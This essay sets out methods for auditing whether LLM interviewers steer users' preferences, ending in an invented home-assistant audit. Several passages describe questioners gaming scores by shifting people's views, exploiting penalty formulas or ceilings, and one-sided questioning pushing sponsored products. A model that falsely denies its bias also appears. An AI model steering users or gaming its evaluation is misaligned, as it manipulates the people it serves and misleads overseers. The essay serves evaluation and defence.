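*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model tracks how much the person seems to care about each feature and selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain (EIG). GPT-4 then puts that comparison into words. The main score sums the improvement in prediction accuracy over its starting level across the whole dialogue, so early improvements count for more. A questioner that changed people's preferences early in the dialogue would therefore score very well.

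The simulations come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Participants repeated the surveys and experiments two weeks later, which shows how consistently they answer. But both rounds followed the interview, so neither shows what people would have said without it. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* acknowledges that the order of its study procedure may have primed participants' answers.

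None of this shows that these questioners steered anyone. GATE's comparison between groups found no large shift, and the one-hour interviews didn't improve predictions of people's decisions, so steering can hardly have inflated that score. The problem gets worse once developers use such a score to train a questioner or to pick the best of many versions. Choudhury and colleagues mention several projects that train language models by rewarding questions that lead quickly to the right answer. This is harmless when the target is fixed, but if the target is a real person's later answers, the same training would also reward any question that made people easier to predict.

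A straightforward precaution is to collect some answers before the dialogue, hide them from the questioner, and score the profile against both these and later answers. In the conversion example, the two scores differ by 20 points. A control group will also have some gap, because a profile may match recent answers better for reasons other than the questioner's influence, so only a gap larger than the control group's is suspicious. Each profile is compared with the same person's answers, so if the profiles follow people's shifts, shifts in opposite directions widen the gap instead of cancelling out.

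### Which answers deserve to be the standard

The evaluator still has to decide what a good profile should match. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine the more general question of what an AI system should aim for when its users' preferences can change. They compare eight objectives and find that each either invites unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

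In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. A system that aims to satisfy Bob's final preferences will convert him, while one that aims to satisfy his initial preferences will leave him alone. But if Bob started as a believer, the second system would pull him back to his old views whenever he began to doubt them, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in.

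Their objectives are meant to guide a system's actions, whereas an evaluator only wants to measure the system. The objectives therefore fit the evaluator's purpose only loosely, but their weaknesses still apply.

| Standard for the profile | Closest objective | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers after the dialogue | Final reward | Converting people counts as success |
| Answers before the dialogue | Initial reward | Changes that people welcome count as errors |
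| Answers people would have given without the questioner | Natural shifts reward | Helping people think more clearly than they would have alone earns nothing |
| Later answers, if the dialogue changes nothing | Constrained real-time reward | Only a silent questioner may qualify |

For an audit, the answers a person gave before the dialogue are the best standard for measuring information gained, because the questioner can't alter them. But a questioner could learn exactly what Mara thinks and then talk her out of it, so the evaluator also needs a separate measure of preference change. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. A control group can be used to estimate that evolution for the average person, but not for Mara herself.

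### Combining the two numbers

Let I be the information actually gained about people's earlier preferences, in bits per person. Let C be the share of a questioner's respondents whose first priority changed, minus the same share in a control group. The four questioners below are invented.

| Questioner | I | C | I − 2C | I − 4C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 0.40 | 2% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
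| Thorough | 0.70 | 12% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Leading | 0.14 | 20% | −0.26 | −0.66 |

Reporting I and C separately requires the fewest assumptions. This is enough to rule out the leading questioner, which learns less than the brief one and changes more people. It doesn't settle whether the thorough questioner is better than the brief one, because that depends on how the reader weighs the extra information against the extra change. Separate numbers are also easy to abuse, because a developer can put I in the headline and C in an appendix. Buyers who rank products by the headline number will then reward steering without knowing it.

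The evaluator can instead subtract a weighted penalty:

$$S = I - \lambda C.$$

The weight λ is the number of bits of information that would make up for changing one person's priority. In the table, the thorough questioner scores higher if λ is below 3, and the brief one does if λ is above 3. The rule assumes that such a rate exists, that it is the same for everybody, and that the hundredth changed person matters as much as the first. A questioner can exploit the formula by asking enough good questions to build up a high I, then steering people as much as the total allows. It can also steer on topics that C doesn't cover. If C is an average shift instead of a count of changed people, pushing people in opposite directions carries no penalty because the shifts cancel.

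Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty of this kind on simulated users who choose items from a feed. Training a recommender for long-term engagement drove the users' preferences towards one region, where they were easier to satisfy. The penalised version had to do well by other standards too. With r for the value of the items a user chooses, judged by the preferences in brackets, its objective was

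$$r(\text{current}) + \nu_1\,r(\text{initial}) + \nu_2\,r(\text{natural}).$$

"Natural" preferences are those the user would have developed with random recommendations, and all three terms had equal weight in the experiment.

| Items judged by | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

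The unpenalised recommender left users with items that were worthless by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues consider a slight loss, though a company might disagree. Carroll and colleagues also warn against a system that tries to freeze people's preferences, which a penalty based only on the initial ones would encourage.

Their experiment also shows how a penalty can fail. Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so in a second test they estimated those preferences with a model of the users. When they trained a recommender on that model without the penalty, its estimated value by natural preferences was 1.48, but its true value was −1.83. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But if a developer trained a questioner against an estimate of C, it could learn to change people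 in ways the estimate misses.

The penalty usefully ignores changes of mind that don't affect the value of the recommended items. An evaluator of Mara's assistant could apply this idea by counting settings instead of bits. If her profile chooses ten location settings, and nine are right by her later answers but only six by her earlier ones, the change counts as three settings. The evaluator could measure the information gained as how many more settings the profile gets right, by her earlier answers, than a guess made without the dialogue. Using the same unit for both would make λ much easier to discuss.

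Another approach is to set a ceiling c on change and maximise information below it:

$$\text{maximise } I \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \le c.$$

If the ceiling on preference change is 5%, the brief questioner in the table ranks first. At 15%, the thorough one does, and at zero, only the silent one qualifies. A ceiling avoids weighing preference change against information gained, but it assumes that some change is acceptable. The bound from an equivalence test is a natural choice for the ceiling, since the evaluator already had to justify it.

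A ceiling doesn't reward a questioner for staying far below it, so the developer may end up with one that causes as much preference change as the evaluator allows. That change could also be concentrated in a few people. If one person in eight has never thought about privacy, and the questioner changes the preferences of 40% of them and no one else, the overall figure is only 5%. Separate ceilings for groups that the evaluator names in advance would catch this. The upper end of the confidence interval for C should also be below the ceiling, as in an equivalence test.

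Setting a ceiling and reporting both numbers seems the most defensible of the three for an assistant like Mara's. A weighted penalty suits automated training better, because the developer needs a single number at every step.

No published benchmark appears to score questioners on both information gained and preference change caused. The formal objective that Li and colleagues wrote for GATE trades off the user's effort against the accuracy of the resulting model, and has no term for changing the user. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for models that ask about preferences before answering a request, allows a user's preferences to differ between tasks, but within a task, asking a question only refines the model's estimate of them. The 2022 recommender experiment comes closest, but it concerns recommendations and involved no real people.

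### Finding the questions responsible

A developer who learns that the assistant changes the preferences of 12% of people will want to know which questions cause the change. To find out, the evaluator has to randomise the questions, as with topics, because people's own answers partly determine which questions they get.

Say the assistant has ten questions, and a separate coin toss decides whether each person gets each one. With x for a person's rating before the dialogue, y for the rating afterwards, and z equal to 1 if person i got question k and 0 otherwise, the evaluator fits

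$$y_i = a + b\,x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \tau_k z_{ik} + e_i.$$

Here a and b are constants, e is random error, and τ is the average shift that adding question k causes. Every person contributes to all ten estimates, so with 400 people, about 200 get each question and about 200 don't. If ratings before and after correlate at 0.7, this sample is large enough to detect a shift of about 0.3 points. Ten tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it is wise to retest any suspicious question on new people.

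In an adaptive dialogue, the program has to randomise during the conversation. Each time the assistant chooses a question, the program randomly decides whether to ask it or do something else. Health researchers test phone reminders with a similar design, called a micro-randomised trial. Replacing the question with a neutral one on the same topic measures the effect of the wording, while skipping to another topic also measures the effect of raising the subject. Both estimates include the effects of any later questions that the change leads to.

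Questions that have little effect alone may also have a large effect together. If five questions about who could misuse Mara's location change her preferences only when she is asked all of them, the equation above will give each a small τ. The evaluator can add terms for pairs of questions or, more simply, randomise whole topics instead of single questions.

The evaluator can use the same coin tosses to measure how much information each question adds, by comparing the realised information with and without that question. These results for Mara's assistant are invented.

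| Question | Information added | Shift towards privacy |
|---|---|---|
| "When an app would save you time in return for your location, how do you decide?" | 0.30 bits | 0.05 points |
| "Who can see your location now?" | 0.10 bits | 0.20 points |
| "What would an insurer learn from your location?" | 0.05 bits | 0.40 points |
| "How much time do live bus times save you?" | 0.12 bits | −0.30 points |

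If the effects simply add up, the four questions move people 0.35 points towards privacy. Dropping the insurer question loses 0.05 bits of information and leaves a shift of 0.05 points away from privacy, which is close to balance. Dropping every question with a large effect would be a mistake, because that would also remove the bus question, and the remaining two would move people 0.25 points towards privacy.

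## One audit worked through from transcripts to verdict

An evaluator who uses several of these measures may get conflicting results. The audit below and all its figures are invented. In it, the questions appear neutral, but people's stated values still shift.

A company makes a home assistant that runs the lights, the heating and a doorbell camera. When someone sets it up, a language model asks ten questions about how they weigh privacy against convenience, then scores them from 1 (convenience always first) to 7 (privacy always first). For anyone above 4, the assistant stops keeping voice recordings, so it learns the household's habits more slowly. The company hires an evaluator to find out whether the interview steers people.

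### Forty leading questions in 400 interviews

The evaluator starts with 400 interviews that existing owners agreed to share, containing 4,000 questions. An LLM judge flags 80 of the questions, or 2%. People read all 80 and confirm that 40 are leading, an unsurprising share when leading questions are this rare. They also read a random 400 of the unflagged questions and find none that lead. Even so, about 3 in 400 of the unflagged questions could still be leading, so the judge may have missed up to 29. The 4,000 questions therefore include between 40 and about 70 leading ones, or at most 1.7%.

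*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations typically report a judge's figure without an interval. Its intervals account for chance in both the questions judged and the sample that people check. The range of 40 to 70 accounts only for chance in the checked sample, so it describes these 4,000 questions but not everything the assistant will ever ask.

The raters then label each question by topic. Of the questions, 2,400 raise a privacy concern, such as who might hear a recording, 800 raise an inconvenience, such as having to reset the heating by hand, and 800 raise neither. The three-to-one ratio also holds among owners who began by saying they cared mostly about convenience, so the assistant isn't just following people's interests.

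OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is a precedent for scoring emphasis separately from wording. It scores "asymmetric coverage" apart from faults such as charged language and opinions that the model presents as its own. One-sided coverage was among the three most common forms of bias in the company's models. But that test grades single answers to political questions. An interview question usually covers only one thing, so the imbalance shows up only in a count across the whole interview.

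### A wrong profile from truthful answers

Next, the assistant interviews simulated owners, half with a planted position of 2 and half with 6. The profiles it recovers are on average 0.4 points too far towards privacy. A neutral questionnaire recovers the same owners' positions without bias, so the error comes from the interview.

The planted positions can't change, so this error doesn't require persuasion. The assistant may collect more reasons on one side and base its summary on them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how truthful answers can produce a wrong result in a simulated shop. Each simulated shopper answered one question comparing two features of a product. A separate recommender, which didn't know which product had a sponsor, then chose for them. In one example, two shoppers both said that comfort mattered more than battery life. The first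 cared mostly about comfort, but the second cared mostly about a third feature that nobody had asked about. The recommender chose the same headphones for both, but they were the better choice only for the first shopper.

When Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases, compared with 40% after neutral questions. An LLM judge examined 20 of these conversations and found all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said. It caught the problem only when it checked whether the conversations covered the real trade-off, and it marked all 20 as failing to do so.

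Li's questioner had explicit instructions to be one-sided. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the questioner to stay helpful, changed no choices. The study therefore doesn't show that assistants ask one-sided questions without being told to. In the invented audit, the topic counts already show that this assistant does. The evaluator still doesn't know whether its questions affect real people, and the simulation can't show that.

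### Four groups of 400 people

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator registers a plan. The main outcome is the change in each person's private rating of the trade-off from before the interview to just after it. The evaluator will mainly compare this change with the change among people who answer ten fixed neutral questions, and predicts a difference towards privacy. The evaluator will report steering if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

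The company will accept an interview that changes the recording setting for at most 5% of owners. With the spread of scores assumed in earlier examples, that means a shift of at most 0.19 points in either direction. As in an equivalence test, the company must show that the shift is this small, so the assistant passes only if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.19 and 0.19.

The plan also has to cover the language models used as judge and simulated owners, since an evaluator could try several and report only the one that gives the most convenient result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends fixing the prompts, the settings, the rules for unusable output and the formula for the outcome. It also recommends confirming the result on a model that doesn't exist yet when the plan is registered, because results found by trying many analyses often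 don't transfer to another model. In this audit, the evaluator could commit to rerunning the simulation on the next eligible release.

The human test has four randomly assigned groups of 400. In the reversed version, the assistant asks six questions about inconvenience and two about privacy harms, in the same style as before.

| Group | Mean change towards privacy |
|---|---|
| No questions | 0.02 |
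| Ten fixed neutral questions | 0.10 |
| The assistant | 0.30 |
| The assistant with its emphasis reversed | −0.05 |

Individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The assistant's excess over the fixed questions, with its 95% interval, is

$$0.30 - 0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{400} + \frac{1^2}{400}} = 0.20 \pm 0.14,$$

or 0.06 to 0.34. A week later the excess is 0.05, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.19. Everyone in this invented study came back for the second measurement, which no real study should expect.

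### Reasoning from the results to a verdict

The 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.34 excludes zero, so the interview moved people further towards privacy than the fixed questions did. The assistant also fails the equivalence test, because the 90% interval of 0.08 to 0.32 extends past the bound of 0.19. The true shift could be above the bound, but the study hasn't shown that it is. A shift of 0.20 would change the recording setting for about 5% of owners, and the ends of the 95% interval correspond to about 2% and 9%.

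Thinking about privacy can't explain this excess, since the people who answered fixed questions thought about it too. It might explain their change of 0.10. *Indirect Content Privacy Surveys* (Braunstein, Granka and Staddon, 2011) warns that asking directly about privacy may provoke an emotional reaction and bias the answer. But people who got fixed questions shifted only 0.08 points more than people who got none (interval −0.06 to 0.22), so this audit can't show whether neutral questions have any effect. If the evaluator had compared the assistant only with the group that got no questions, the shift would have looked like 0.28.

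Leading wording is also an unlikely cause of the excess. If it is as rare in the human test as in the earlier transcripts, at most about 70 of the 400 people were asked a leading question. Their answers would have had to shift by more than a point on average to produce the whole excess. If only the 40 confirmed questions were leading, the average shift would have had to be two points.

The reversed version is the best evidence that the choice of topics is responsible. It ended up 0.15 points further towards convenience than the fixed questions (0.01 to 0.29). The two versions differ by 0.35 points (0.21 to 0.49). The effect of the emphasis is half of that difference, about 0.18, and accounts for most of the excess of 0.20. The average change across the two versions is 0.13, close to the 0.10 for fixed questions. An assistant that gave both sides equal time should therefore produce a change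 similar to that of the fixed questions, although the company would have to test that.

Before calling the steering temporary, the evaluator has to test the drop of 0.15 in the excess. The excess was significant just after the interview and not significant a week later, but that alone doesn't show that it shrank. The uncertainty of the drop depends on how closely people's changes at the two times are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the drop is 0.01 to 0.29, which just excludes zero. With no correlation, it would be −0.05 to 0.35, which wouldn't support calling the steering temporary. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. The 90% interval for the excess after a week, −0.07 to 0.17, also lies within the bound, so any remaining excess is small enough for the company to accept.

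The verdict is that the assistant temporarily steers people towards privacy through its choice of topics. Rating the questions one at a time missed this because nearly every question was acceptable by itself.

A temporary shift still has consequences here. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that the values active during a judgement best predict the choice. The home assistant chooses the recording setting at the end of the interview, when the shift is probably near its largest, and keeps that setting after the owner's preference has drifted back. The company should balance the topics and ask again before making the setting permanent.

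The audit doesn't show why the assistant favours privacy topics. The bias may come from the language model or from an interview guide written by someone at the company. The assistant's explanation would be weak evidence, since in the estimation task of Betley and colleagues, Qwen models disclosed their bias but Claude models falsely claimed to have none. Running the same guide on a different model would be more informative.

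The audit also measured how far people moved, which may differ from how wrong their stored profiles are. To check the profiles, the evaluator could compare each stored score with the rating that person gave before the interview.

### Results that would have changed the verdict

Each row below changes one result and leaves the others as they were.

| Different result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The fixed questions move people by 0.28, so the excess is 0.02 | The assistant passes, because the 90% interval (−0.10 to 0.14) is within the bound. Thinking about the subject probably moves people. |
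| The reversed version moves people by 0.30 | The assistant steers, but the balance of topics isn't the cause. Wording, follow-ups and praise are the next suspects. |
| The excess after a week is still 0.20 | The steering lasts at least a week. |
| Each group has 100 people, with the same averages | Undetermined, because the interval for the excess is −0.08 to 0.48. |

This table omits the three-to-one ratio because the ratio alone can't determine the verdict. In the first row, the assistant passes with the same imbalance in topics. The company might still want to balance the topics, since the next group of owners may be easier to influence.

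### When the wording and the shift disagree

The next step depends on the results of both the transcripts and the human test. "Shift" means more movement than in a neutral control, and "no shift" means the interval lies within the bound. If the interval is too wide to establish either, the evaluator needs to test more people before using the table.

| | Shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged wording | Rewrite the flagged questions and test again on new people. If the shift remains, count topics and follow-ups. | Compare answers given during the dialogue with private ones, since people may have agreed only at the time. Rewrite the questions anyway. |
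| Unflagged wording | Count topics, follow-ups, praise and omissions from the summary, then test a version with the emphasis reversed. | Check that the test detects a questioner built to steer, and that opposite shifts aren't cancelling out. Then approve this version for this subject. |

The invented home assistant belongs in the lower left cell. The upper right cell is probably the most tempting to misread. A developer can cite the lack of a shift and an opponent can cite the flagged wording, but neither fact establishes whether the stored profile's answers are accurate.

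### What the report has to disclose

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) lists 14 items that a panel of 80 researchers voted to require. They include the exact model version, the date of access, the prompts, any human validation of the output and the researchers' competing interests. Conversation transcripts are optional because they didn't get the necessary two-thirds of votes. An audit of steering should treat them as essential, because readers can't check the three-to-one ratio without them. Interviews about home life are private, so the evaluator may have to publish only the questions and their topic labels, remove anything that quotes the owner, and let an independent reviewer read the unpublished parts.

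A model's name isn't enough to identify it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that companies can withdraw or silently update models, and recommends keeping the full prompts exactly as sent and the complete, unprocessed output. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) adds any further training or other modification of the model to the list of things to record. Rahman and colleagues give the version of each of their three chatbots and the setting that controls randomness, and state that they didn't fix a random seed. They also explain how the final wording of their research questions differs from the registered wording.

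An audit should describe its control groups in as much detail as the assistant. *DeliberationBench* prints the instructions for both the chatbot under test and its control chatbot, which had to keep to the subject of travel. In the home assistant audit, readers need all ten fixed questions to judge whether they are neutral. They also need the exact rating question to see what it measures. Colnago, Cranor and colleagues distinguish privacy attitudes, preferences, concerns, expectations, decisions and behaviour, all of which surveys try to measure. Someone could become 0.20 points more *concerned* about recordings and still prefer to keep them.

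*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting whether a figure is raw or corrected, how people checked the judge, and what the intervals cover. A report comparing two models should also state whether the judge is equally accurate on both. This applies to the assistant and its reversed version, because a judge might recognise a leading question about privacy more easily than one about convenience.

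| Disclose | For the home assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Full instructions for the assistant, its reversed version, the judge and the simulated owners |
| Model versions | Exact version, settings, dates of use and any extra training for each model |
| Criteria set in advance | The dated plan, with the predicted direction, main comparison, 0.19 bound and one-week delay, and every departure from it |
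| Items | The rating question, its scale and when people answered it |
| Controls | The ten fixed questions, how the emphasis was reversed, the time each group took and how many people left |
| Transcripts | The questions, the labelling rules, and the counts of 2,400, 800 and 800 |
| Judge | 80 questions flagged, 40 confirmed, 400 others checked, and how well the human raters agreed |
| Results | The mean change in all four groups at both times, with intervals, and the correlation behind the word "temporary" |
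| Interests | Who paid for the audit, and whether the company could change or withhold the report |
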